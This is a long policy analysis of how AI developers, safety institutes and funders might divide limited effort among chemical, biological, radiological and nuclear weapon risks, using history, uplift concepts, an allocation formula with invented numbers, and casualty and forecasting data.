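# Dividing AI safety and policy effort among nuclear, biological and chemical risks

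## The four kinds of weapon and the effort to be divided

AI policy usually treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a group. The concern is that a capable AI model could help someone make one by explaining the science, planning the work or finding the mistake in a failed attempt. AI companies, government institutes and charitable foundations work to prevent this by testing models for dangerous knowledge, building filters, writing rules and paying for research. They have few specialists and limited budgets, so work on one kind of weapon, or domain, leaves less time for the others.

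### What each weapon is and what it takes to make

A chemical weapon harms people through the toxic properties of a substance. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans such weapons and covers much more than gas-filled shells. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, any toxic chemical or ingredient for one counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. The maker needs knowledge of chemistry, practical skill with dangerous substances, the starting chemicals and a way to release the chemical. Much of this has ordinary industrial uses, so the legal definition depends on intent.

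Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins among people, animals or plants. *Biological weapons*, an introduction from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes them as generally having two parts, an agent and a delivery mechanism. Making one takes some knowledge of microbiology, a source for the agent, laboratory equipment and a good deal of hands-on skill, much of which people learn by practice and seldom write down. Some of the diseases are contagious, so the harm can spread far beyond the place of release, and investigators may struggle to tell an attack from a natural outbreak. Biological and chemical weapons overlap, since toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fall under both the chemical and the biological treaty.

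UNODA's *Radiological weapons* (1982) defines a radiological weapon as one that scatters radioactive material to injure people without a nuclear explosion. The familiar example is the "dirty bomb". Making one takes little scientific knowledge, and the main obstacle is getting the material, which is used in hospitals and industry. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies study ordered by the US Congress, judges that terrorists are more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon because the material is easier to get, but that the danger to life is far lower. The damage would be mostly economic, along with public fear.

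Nuclear weapons explode by splitting or fusing atoms. Building one requires special material that only large industrial facilities can produce, along with design expertise and precise engineering. States control nearly all the weapons, material and expertise. The National Academies point out that a terrorist group would therefore need a state's help, a failure of a state's controls or a state's collapse.

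The bottleneck, the step that most limits an actor, therefore differs between domains. This matters for AI because a language model can supply knowledge and advice, and perhaps some substitute for experience, but not materials such as uranium. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its models, OpenAI (2023) singled out biological and chemical threats because their material requirements "are not as onerous".

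### Who divides the effort

The developers of the most advanced models have three things to divide. One is the time of the staff who run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. These staff were scarce at the end of 2023. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* reported that OpenAI's preparedness team had four members, including its head, and expected to reach 15 to 20. The team's framework tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and models that act on their own. Dividing the four members evenly among these categories would have left one person to cover all four kinds of weapon.

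OpenAI planned to test each model with and without its protections, test versions specially trained for the misuse in question, and repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. A company that tests chemistry, biology and nuclear science separately has to do most of this three times.

Developers also divide their work on classifiers, automated filters that read conversations with a model and flag or block the dangerous ones. A filter for one domain needs its own examples, upkeep and experts to judge borderline cases.

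Refusals also affect legitimate users. A refusal that stops a would-be attacker may also stop a toxicologist, a vaccine researcher or a student preparing for an exam. Under the definitions, the same chemical can be a weapon or a raw material depending on its intended use, and a filter that receives only the question can't reliably determine that use. If it makes too many mistakes, customers leave or stop trusting the product, so the tolerance of legitimate users is another limited resource that developers need to use carefully.

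Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, are short of qualified staff and time. Much of what a tester must know to judge a model's answer to a nuclear question is secret, so testers need both the right scientific training and the right security clearance. Few people have both, and weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies want to hire them too. When an institute tests a model before release, it has only the time between getting access and the launch.

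Funders divide grants among research groups, and legislators divide their attention, which is harder to measure but just as limited. A legislature that spends its one AI bill of the session on screening synthetic DNA will probably not return to radioactive sources that year. According to the National Academies, because the United States has so far prevented nuclear terrorism, people can come to believe that the threat has gone, while other challenges "syphon away attention and resources". The National Academies committee saw this starting as security agencies turned from terrorism to rivalry with other great powers, and it asked the White House to review agency budgets for signs of underinvestment. It also looked to foundations to support the research and policy institutes working on the problem. Nuclear terrorism was losing attention because nobody was deciding how to divide it, rather than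 because anyone had decided that the threat deserved less.

### How the four came to share a label

The grouping of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons dates back at least to 1948, when a United Nations commission on conventional armaments defined weapons of mass destruction, partly to mark off what lay outside its own work. UNODA's *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes the list as "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The drafters grouped these weapons by the scale of destruction they expected, which for radiological weapons was a guess. More than thirty years later, UNODA still wrote that nobody was known to have developed one.

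Diplomats have since gone back to treating the four kinds of weapon separately. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each have their own treaties. The UN General Assembly's *Radiological weapons* (2023) calls radiological weapons "distinct and separate" from the other three, and was still urging states to begin talks on a binding ban on their use.

The abbreviation "CBRN" comes from the military. *The Chemical Corps' Conversion From NBC To CBRN* (Hauer, 2007) traces how the US Army's chemical branch took on biological warfare in 1942 and radiological warfare in 1949. "CBR" became the official term in 1951. "ABC", for atomic, biological and chemical, was also in use until the hydrogen bomb made "atomic" look dated. "NBC" took over from the mid-1970s, and Army doctrine changed to "CBRN" on 26 August 2005.

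Hauer attributes the new acronym to the need to deal with toxic industrial materials and radiological devices as well as military weapons, and to a growing role in counterterrorism and domestic emergencies. One of the events behind the change was the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin. The grouping makes sense for an army, since the same soldiers, with the same masks and decontamination equipment, may have to respond to any of the four. It was a category for people dealing with contamination. A later section discusses whether it also suits people who are trying to stop a weapon from being made.

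The label entered AI policy over a few months in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed that companies publish policies stating which model abilities would trigger stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023. That October, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which covered AI broadly and included a section on CBRN threats. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

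The order covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons but was mostly about biological ones. According to a clause-by-clause review by Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group on AI governance, it directed the Secretary of Energy to develop tests for nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, and the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on AI and CBRN as a whole. But it named only biological weapons when it required companies to report the results of their own adversarial tests for weapons risks. It also set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data and laid out a programme for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. It contained no comparably specific measures for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Homeland Security report reached the White House in April 2024, and Axios' *DHS* (2024) presented its findings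 as a biosecurity story when they came out that June.

OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023, with a single CBRN category. OpenAI said it grouped risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list fairly short. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By March 2025 twelve had done so. In METR's tabulation, seven of the twelve policies cover CBRN as a whole, two cover chemical and biological risks, two cover only biological risks, and one covers none of the four. No company tracked nuclear or radiological risks without also tracking biological ones.

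### What uplift means

All these policies depend on some notion of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other available tools. On OpenAI's scale, a model has the lowest risk level if it is about as useful to a weapon-maker as textbooks and search engines. Such a model may contain alarming information but add almost nothing to what a weapon-maker could do without it.

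In an invented example, 100 people with the same background attempt a difficult technical task using books and the internet, and 10 succeed. Another 100 like them also have an AI model, and 15 succeed. The uplift is five extra successes per 100 people, or a factor of 1.5. Without the first group's result, no one could tell whether the model had helped.

The measured uplift depends on the comparison group. If search engines improve until 13 people succeed without the model, the uplift falls to two per hundred, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, avoids this by fixing the comparison at the online resources of 2023. This keeps the baseline constant, but it also means counting as uplift some help that an attacker could now find elsewhere.

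How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. A model that turns a novice into a passable technician may not help an expert. OpenAI therefore put help to experts with known threats at its "medium" level and help to people with basic training at "high". Anthropic has separate thresholds for helping people with a basic science education and for helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources. States hold nearly everything needed to build nuclear weapons, so a test on novices could miss how much a model helps the actors most able to use it.

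Suppose, finally, that the task in the example is only the first half of a project, and that the second half requires a material that governments guard. If nobody in either group can get it, 15 people finish the first half instead of 10, but nobody completes the project. Real evaluations mostly measure tasks like the first half. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) summarizes the findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to that summary, the report found that AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that it remains substantially uncertain how much this raises the real-world risk, because producing such weapons is hard in practice.

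### Three questions that people run together

People who disagree about priorities are often answering different questions. Someone who says that nuclear weapons should come first may mean only that they would do the most harm if used. That judgment need not involve AI, since a nuclear explosion in a city or a deadly contagious disease would be far worse than a dirty bomb with or without language models.

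Ranking the weapons by uplift, or how much AI raises the likelihood of each, can give a quite different order from ranking them by destructiveness. The main obstacle to a very destructive weapon may be one that advice cannot remove, while people trying to build a less destructive one may lack exactly the advice that a model can give.

This report is about where the next hour of work would prevent the most harm, which neither answer settles. That depends on severity and uplift, but also on what other people have already done and whether the hour would change anything. For example, a developer might be convinced that AI adds most to biological risk, but already have a well-tested biological filter and a dozen outside groups probing it. Another hour on that filter might find a rare failure, while an hour on an untested chemistry filter might find a common one. The biological filter could still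 be the better use of the hour if existing controls on materials already prevent what the chemistry filter guards against.

The answer also depends on who is doing the work. The National Academies say the key to preventing nuclear terrorism is denying access to the weapon, the material or the facility. A government or a foundation can pay for better guarding of nuclear material, but an engineer who tunes a chatbot's refusals has no comparable way to protect it. Even an engineer who fully agrees that nuclear weapons are horrific could do more good by working on something else.

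## A rule for dividing the next unit of effort

Charitable foundations faced this problem before AI companies did. A donor who can support anything has to compare, say, malaria with prison reform, and no common measurement covers both. One method compares causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. It leads to a formula for splitting a fixed amount of effort, which applies to weapon domains as much as to diseases.

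### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The method took shape at GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The project later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Holden Karnofsky (2013) described a search for very important causes where progress looked possible and donors had invested too little. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, he applied the same tests to political campaigns: how much good a victory would do, how likely it was, and how many campaigners already wanted the same thing.

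Lead poisoning is a clear case. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, puts deaths from lead exposure at about 900,000 a year, close to the toll of HIV/AIDS. HIV/AIDS received about $10 billion a year in philanthropy and aid, while lead received $10–15 million. Progress was also possible. In Bangladesh, where lead chromate was often used to brighten turmeric, researchers and the government cut the share of contaminated samples from 47 percent in 2019 to zero in 2021. Oehlsen, a managing director at Open Philanthropy, uses the three factors as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness when nobody can estimate it directly.

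The careers charity 80,000 Hours made the connection to cost-effectiveness exact. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors so that they multiply together:

good done per extra unit = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra unit)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done by one more unit of effort, such as a year of someone's work. Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, that share might be 10 percent or more where progress is easy and 1 percent where it is slow. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in total effort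 from one extra unit.

Suppose five people work on a problem, solving it would save 1,000 lives, and doubling the effort would solve 10 percent of it. A sixth person would add 20 percent to the effort, solve about 2 percent of the problem and save about 20 lives. If 50 people already worked on it, one more would save about two lives.

### From three factors to a formula

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, started from a different question, how much research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is, and reached almost the same product. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of the total effort has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves the problem. The value of one more unit is then kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the effort so far and k measures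 tractability.

Cotton-Barratt also gives a way to estimate k. If there is a probability p of success by the time total effort grows from z to y, then k is about p ÷ ln(y/z), where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises by the same amount each time its input doubles. For a 50 percent chance of success, k is about 0.11 if total effort must grow a hundredfold and about 0.07 if it must grow a thousandfold. A tenfold error in the effort needed therefore changes k by a factor of only 1.5. Coefficient Giving came to a similar view through experience. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, it puts more weight on importance than it once did and less on tractability, which is hard to predict. Tractability still matters when the available work can't solve a problem at all, because p, and therefore k, is then close to zero.

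For weapons, the benefit B is the AI-attributable harm that the work could prevent. Expected harm is the probability of each possible harm times its size, summed over all of them, and AI-attributable harm is the part of it that would not occur without AI assistance. Multiply this by tractability and the result is a single weight, w, for each domain. With existing effort e, the next unit is worth w/e. As new effort x accumulates, the value of a further unit falls to w/(e + x), and adding up all the units gives w ln(e + x), less a constant that no decision can change. The planner's task is therefore to choose the new effort in each domain so as to maximise

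the sum over all domains of wᵢ ln(eᵢ + xᵢ),

where the xᵢ add up to the effort available and none of them is negative.

If an hour would do more good in chemistry than in biology, the planner should move it there. Moving it lowers the value of the next hour in chemistry and raises it in biology. Moving hours stops helping once wᵢ/(eᵢ + xᵢ) is equal in every domain that receives any. A domain gets nothing if even its first new hour is worth less than that common value. Oehlsen describes Open Philanthropy's global health grants in the same way, saying that the foundation shifts money between causes until the last dollar in each does about the same good.

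Engineers use this mathematics to divide a transmitter's power among channels, and call it water-filling. *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Hill and colleagues, gives an example with three channels, starting levels of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and one unit of power. The best split is 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, which brings all three to the same level. The general proof uses conditions that William Karush derived in a 1939 master's thesis and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker rediscovered in 1951, according to TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*.

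When the weights are unequal, the rule divides new effort so that every domain receiving some ends up with the same ratio of total effort, existing plus new, to weight. A domain whose existing effort already puts it above that ratio receives none.

### Ten person-years, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A planner has ten person-years to divide among biological, nuclear and chemical risks. The example leaves out radiological risk to keep the arithmetic short. The table gives the best split under two sets of weights, one moderate and one lopsided.

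| Domain | Existing person-years | Moderate weight | New person-years | Lopsided weight | New person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 70 | 3.1 | 90 | 9.7 |
| Nuclear | 2 | 20 | 4.6 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 3 | 0 |

Under the moderate weights, the next person-year is worth 70/20, or 3.5, in biology and 10 in either nuclear or chemistry. Nuclear and chemistry therefore share the first 5.6 person-years, after which a further person-year in either is also worth 3.5. All three domains then share the rest in proportion to their weights, until a further person-year is worth about 3.0 in each. Biology receives 31 percent of the new effort despite carrying 70 percent of the weight, because it already had so much.

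The lopsided weights reverse the order. The first person-year is now worth 4.5 in biology, 3.5 in nuclear and 3.0 in chemistry. The first 5.7 person-years all go to biology, and nuclear gets a share only when the value of another person-year in biology has fallen to 3.5. Chemistry gets nothing, because its first person-year is worth 3.00, less than the final common value of 3.03 in biology and nuclear.

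The answer changes this much because the weights set shares of the *total* effort, while only the new effort is being divided. When every domain receives some new effort, each domain's share of the total equals its share of the weight. The total is 33 person-years, 23 old and ten new, so each percentage point of weight moves a third of a person-year. Raising biology's weight from 70 to 90 raises its target from 23.1 to 29.7 person-years. The extra 6.6 person-years are a fifth of the total effort but about two-thirds of the new effort.

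A planner who uses the moderate split when the lopsided weights are true gets about 68 percent of the benefit that ten person-years could have brought, and one who makes the opposite mistake gets about 67 percent. An equal split, which needs no analysis, yields 98 percent under the moderate weights and 69 percent under the lopsided ones.

These gaps are also small by the standards of people who use the method. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when one problem scores about a hundred times better than another, and it considers a gap of thirtyfold or less a close call. In the example, the value of the next person-year differs by less than a factor of three. The formula can turn a difference that nobody can measure reliably into a split that looks precise to one decimal place.

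### Testing the assumptions

**Returns.** Using a logarithm means assuming that doubling the effort in a domain halves the value of the next hour. 80,000 Hours considers this the most likely pattern, on the grounds that people take the best opportunities first. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that this argument largely assumes its conclusion, and describes conditions in which returns are worse than logarithmic.

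The best split depends on how quickly the value of extra effort falls, even if the planner knows exactly what the next hour is worth today. With the moderate example's starting values of 3.5, 10 and 10, the logarithmic curve gives biology 3.1 of the ten person-years. If doubling the effort cut the value of the next hour by only 30 percent, biology would get nothing, because nuclear and chemistry would stay attractive for longer. If doubling cut it by three-quarters, biology would get 6.3, because the value of more work in those two smaller domains would fall quickly.

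Some work is also useless until it reaches a certain size. Suppose a usable set of chemistry tests takes four person-years in total. The moderate split leaves chemistry with 3.3, which is too few. The planner then has to compare two whole packages. One gives three new person-years to chemistry, 2.6 to biology and 4.4 to nuclear. The other gives none to chemistry, 4.9 to biology and 5.1 to nuclear. 80,000 Hours thinks such increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole fields, so a single AI company should worry about them more than a large foundation should.

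The figure for existing effort should include only work that does the same job as the new work. Counting 200 treaty inspectors as nuclear effort would cut the value of the next nuclear person-year from 10 to 0.1, and the nuclear share from 4.6 person-years to zero. But an inspector who checks uranium stocks doesn't test language models, so the easy discoveries in that testing remain to be made. The inspector's work belongs in the weight, because guarding uranium reduces the harm that a model's advice could lead to. Oehlsen similarly counts only spending on the same problem through channels that the foundation might itself fund. Karnofsky noticed that a field can have plenty of academic research and hardly any think-tank work.

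The opposite error is to measure importance for a broad problem while counting only a narrow kind of work on it. The forum writer Lizka warns against this in *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post about back-of-the-envelope estimates of this kind. Someone could credit nuclear safeguards on chatbots with preventing all nuclear war, note that only two people work on them, and conclude that they are the best investment in the world. But most of the risk of nuclear war comes from conflict between governments, where a chatbot filter has no effect. Lizka gives the example of an imaginary programme to vaccinate 100 people. If the programme is redefined to include 100,000 more people in a war zone whom nobody can reach, its importance rises a thousandfold, but the money still goes to the same 100 people.

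Existing effort should include effort that others are about to add. If a government will soon hire five people to test models for nuclear knowledge, existing nuclear effort is effectively seven person-years, and its share under the moderate weights falls from 4.6 to 0.6. An estimate of existing effort that is close to zero also needs checking, because dividing by it makes even a trivial domain look urgent. A radiological domain with a weight of only 1 and a tenth of a person-year of existing effort would start with a value of 10, the same as nuclear and chemistry. 80,000 Hours guards against this by assuming that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. In this example the damage would be small, since the radiological domain would receive only about a quarter of a person-year.

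**Shared safeguards.** The formula treats each hour as belonging to one domain, but some work protects several at once. Better checks on who is using a model, for instance, could hinder both a would-be poisoner and a would-be bomb-maker. The value of such work is the sum of its benefits in each domain. At the end of the moderate example, a person-year is worth the same in all three domains, so shared work is better than specialised work if it is more than a third as effective in each. A planner should therefore look for shared work before dividing the remaining effort, and should check that it helps in each domain.

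Attackers who find one route closed may try another. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but led to more assassinations in the long run. An earlier study by William Landes had found a sharp fall in hijackings after 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders's reanalysis found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced the hijackings roughly one for one.

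The weight for a domain should therefore be net of any harm that moves to other domains. Suppose that blocking a chemical attempt prevents one unit of expected harm, and that half of the people blocked turn to biology. If a biological attempt by those people carries 0.4 units of expected harm, blocking the chemical route still prevents 0.8 units overall. If it carries three units, blocking the chemical route adds half a unit. The estimate for the biological attempt should reflect these particular people, including the high chance that they would fail. It would be lower for a group that chose chemistry because biology was too difficult, unless a model also helped the group with the biology.

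It is unclear how well the hijacking evidence carries over. A group that can seize an aircraft can probably also kidnap someone, but growing a pathogen takes different skills and equipment from making a nerve agent, so switching should be slower. Enders and Sandler also found that some attack types complemented each other, so a policy against one could reduce another. Both the sign and the size of the correction are therefore uncertain, but there is a fairly strong case for protecting the most harmful alternative route before the others or along with them.

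### Alternatives to maximising expected value

Under the formula, a planner gives a domain no effort whenever its first hour is worth even slightly less than an hour elsewhere. Many people will find that reckless and want a minimum share for every domain. With a floor of one person-year per domain, the lopsided split becomes eight person-years for biology and one each for nuclear and chemistry. If the lopsided weights are correct, the floor reduces the benefit by about 4 percent. If the moderate weights are correct, it raises the benefit by about 26 percent compared with the lopsided split without a floor. The floor is worth adopting if the planner sees at least a 15 percent chance that the moderate weights are correct.

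A defender of expected value can reply that a planner with such doubts should have included them in the weights. Because the total is proportional to the weights, a planner who thinks the two sets are equally likely to be right can average them, which gives 80, 13.5 and 6.5. The formula then assigns 6.4, 2.5 and 1.1 person-years, so every domain is above the floor without a special rule.

This reply works when people can attach probabilities to their doubts, but less well when they disagree about values, such as how much future generations count, and have no agreed way to average their views. Coefficient Giving handles such disagreements by dividing its money among several broad outlooks, each with its own idea of how to do good. A floor for each domain is a cruder version of the same policy. It also keeps at least one person in each domain who would notice if the risk changed, a benefit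 that the formula for a single year's budget leaves out. But a floor below the minimum useful size wastes the effort, so reserving one person-year for chemical risks is worthwhile only if one person can achieve something in that time.

A different view gives priority to harm that could end civilisation. 80,000 Hours leans this way because it puts great weight on future generations, and it cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to judge actions by whether they raise or lower that risk. Expected value can account for much of this view. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, even without counting the generations that would never be born. Counting them gives more weight to any domain that could cause such a catastrophe, perhaps enormously more, and the division of effort may then resemble the lopsided case or be even more uneven.

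A strict priority on preventing extinction goes further than this, since no amount of lesser harm could outweigh the smallest change in extinction risk. An hour of work that lowered that risk by one part in a trillion would take priority over an hour that was certain to save a city. That is hard to accept, and it makes the whole division depend on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate. Lizka urges caution about defending a project that probably won't work by saying it would be worth a vast amount if it did. Someone who holds the extinction view can express it in the weights, so others can see how much of the final split depends on it.

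The last alternative is to put effort first into learning the weights. In the example, a planner who thinks the two sets of weights are equally likely should be willing to give up slightly more than one of the ten person-years to find out for certain which is right. A real study would be worth less because it would leave some doubt, and it would be worth nothing if every plausible result led to the same split. But real weights could differ by much more than these two sets do, which would make learning them more valuable.

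Foundations limit the effort they spend on learning by investigating in stages. In 2013 Karnofsky planned to examine many causes for about 20 hours each, then spend about three months on each of the few that looked best. Coefficient Giving still works this way, and sometimes makes small exploratory grants before it commits to a field. The same work can also both provide information and reduce risk. 80,000 Hours points out that a problem nobody has tried to solve may be easier than people think. The first careful test of a model's chemistry knowledge might find a fault to fix, and would also show whether chemistry deserved a weight of 3 or 10.

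## Estimating severity and what existing controls already prevent

The weights in the ten-person-year example were invented. Real weights have to be estimated from several factors, two of which have little to do with AI. One is severity, or how many people an attack of each kind could kill. The other is how much of the danger guards, inspectors and suppliers already prevent, and would still prevent whatever a chatbot told its users.

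### What past events have killed

Estimates of deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki range from about 110,000 to about 210,000. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020), traces the low figure to American surveys made soon after the war and the high one to a later re-estimate led by Japanese scientists. These two attacks are the only uses of nuclear weapons in war. A state carried out both, and many of today's warheads are far more powerful than the bombs used then.

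Chemical weapons have a longer record. Armies killed roughly 90,000 people with gas in the First World War. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons. Human Rights Watch reported in *Genocide in Iraq* (1993) that at least 3,200 people died, based on the names its researchers had gathered from survivors. The figure most often given is 5,000. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack is usually said to have killed 13 people, and a fourteenth victim died of her injuries in 2020. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack, had trained chemists, a great deal of money and its own factory, yet the Iraqi air force killed over 200 times as many people at Halabja. An average of the two death tolls would therefore be a poor estimate of severity for either a state or a terrorist group.

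The best-known recent biological attack, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, killed five people and made 17 others ill. But anthrax doesn't pass from person to person, so the letters are a poor guide to the severity of an attack with a contagious disease. Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China before and during the Second World War, and historians still dispute how many died. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives contagion as the first of its two reasons for singling out biology.

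No one has caused a pandemic on purpose, as far as anyone knows, so estimates of how severe one could be usually rely on natural pandemics. The influenza of 1918 killed about 50 million people, by the most common estimate. That was nearly 3 percent of everyone then alive, and the same share today would be more than 200 million people. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021.

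Natural pandemics show how bad a contagious disease can be, but a deliberate release could do less harm or more. Medicine is much better than in 1918, and a pathogen grown in a laboratory may spread poorly or not at all. But an attacker could choose an agent for its harm and release it in several places. Natural pandemics also give no basis for estimating how likely anyone is to produce such a disease.

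The standard case for radiological material is an accident in Goiânia, Brazil. In 1987, scrap collectors there took a caesium source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic, and people who admired its blue glow carried pieces home. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (1988), counted four deaths and 249 contaminated people. Authorities monitored about 112,000 residents and demolished several houses. The death toll leaves out most of that damage, so a planner who cares about economic loss and public fear should estimate them separately for radiological risk.

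### Why typical attacks and worst cases give different rankings

Every number in the next table is invented for illustration. The table covers only attacks by non-state groups. For each domain, it multiplies the yearly chance of an attack by the deaths the attack would cause, once for a typical attack and once for the worst plausible one.

| Domain | Typical attack: chance × deaths | Expected deaths a year | Worst plausible attack: chance × deaths | Expected deaths a year |
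|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 20% × 20 | 4 | 0.1% × 5,000 | 5 |
| Biological | 2% × 5 | 0.1 | 0.01% × 20 million | 2,000 |
| Radiological | 1% × 4 | 0.04 | 0.1% × 500 | 0.5 |
| Nuclear | none | 0 | 0.05% × 100,000 | 50 |

Chemical weapons rank first among typical attacks but third among the worst ones, while nuclear weapons rank last among typical attacks and second among the worst. Expected harm is the sum of both columns, and for biology nearly all of it comes from an event with a one-in-10,000 chance each year.

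Past attacks cannot confirm or refute an estimate that the chance of a deliberate pandemic is as low as 0.01 percent a year. If that estimate were right, the chance of seeing no such attack in fifty years would be 99.5 percent. If the true chance were a hundred times higher, at 1 percent a year, the chance of seeing none would still be about 60 percent. Fifty years without a deliberate pandemic therefore rule out only a very high rate. Someone who estimates severity from the average past attack is in effect assigning the worst case a probability of zero.

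The opposite habit, looking only at the worst case, makes the whole ranking depend on a guess about probability. In the table, biology ranks ahead of nuclear until the probability of its worst case falls by a factor of 40, to one in 400,000 a year. That margin is large enough if the guess could be wrong by a factor of ten, but not if it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The planner should write down the factor at which the order changes, because colleagues can argue about that more usefully than about the probability itself.

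The nuclear row would be very different if it included war between states. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could lead to more than five billion deaths from famine. But those countries already have nuclear weapons, so for this decision severity must count only deaths from weapons that someone might make with an AI model's help.

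### What forecasters have estimated

Since the record is so thin, researchers have asked people for probabilities directly. The answers depend heavily on the question.

The office of US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 security experts for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), which usefully covers all four domains. The office asked how likely an attack of each kind was somewhere in the world within ten years. The average answers were about 29 percent for a nuclear explosion and 40 percent for a radiological attack, with major biological and chemical attacks in between. Radiological attacks, the least deadly of the four, ranked highest because the question did not account for deaths.

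In the ten years after the experts made their forecasts, there was no nuclear or radiological attack of the kind they considered, while a sarin attack on Ghouta, Syria, killed at least several hundred people in 2013. A decade without such a nuclear or radiological attack doesn't refute a forecast of 29 percent, but it is a reason to be wary of the experts' numbers, especially as they gave them only four years after the attacks of September 2001.

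*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports forecasts of much larger disasters from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. In one set of questions, participants estimated the chance that a given cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. For nuclear weapons, the median estimate was 4 percent among superforecasters and 8 percent among experts. For engineered pathogens, the medians were about 1 percent and 3 percent.

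When asked about human extinction instead, the experts reversed the order, giving a probability of about 1 percent for engineered pathogens and half that for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters gave far lower figures for both and still rated nuclear weapons the more likely cause. The ranking therefore depends on how severe an event must be for a planner to count it as a catastrophe, and on which group the planner believes. The nuclear forecasts also include wars fought with existing arsenals, so a planner would have to lower them substantially to estimate the risk from AI assistance.

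The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) comes closest to what a planner needs. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent assuming AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to about 0.4 percent if governments also required suppliers to screen DNA orders and developers kept such models closed and well protected.

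These are opinions, and "human-caused" is broader than "deliberate". But 0.3 percent is thirty times the chance in the table for an event with a much lower threshold, which suggests how far apart two reasonable-looking inputs can be. The experts also expected existing kinds of control, if properly enforced, to cancel most of the risk AI would add. Whether that is plausible depends on what the controls do.

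### What still stands if knowledge becomes free

If everyone who wanted a weapon had a patient expert to answer every question, controls on information would prevent nothing. The remaining protection would come from the difficulty of getting materials and equipment, the need for practical skill, and the risk of being caught. The amount of that protection differs a good deal among the four domains.

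**Nuclear.** Most of the existing protection would still work if AI spread knowledge of weapons physics, because it relies on controlling materials and equipment. A nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments guard their stocks, and supplier countries require export licences for equipment that could produce more. The IAEA inspects countries without nuclear weapons to check that they have not diverted material from civilian use.

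IAEA inspectors audit nuclear material but do not guard it, so preventing theft depends on national police, locks and staff vetting. Nor do they inspect most military material in the nuclear-armed states. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the IAEA obtained wider powers only afterwards. A government that already has enrichment plants has passed the main bottleneck, and expert advice could help it far more than it could help any terrorist group.

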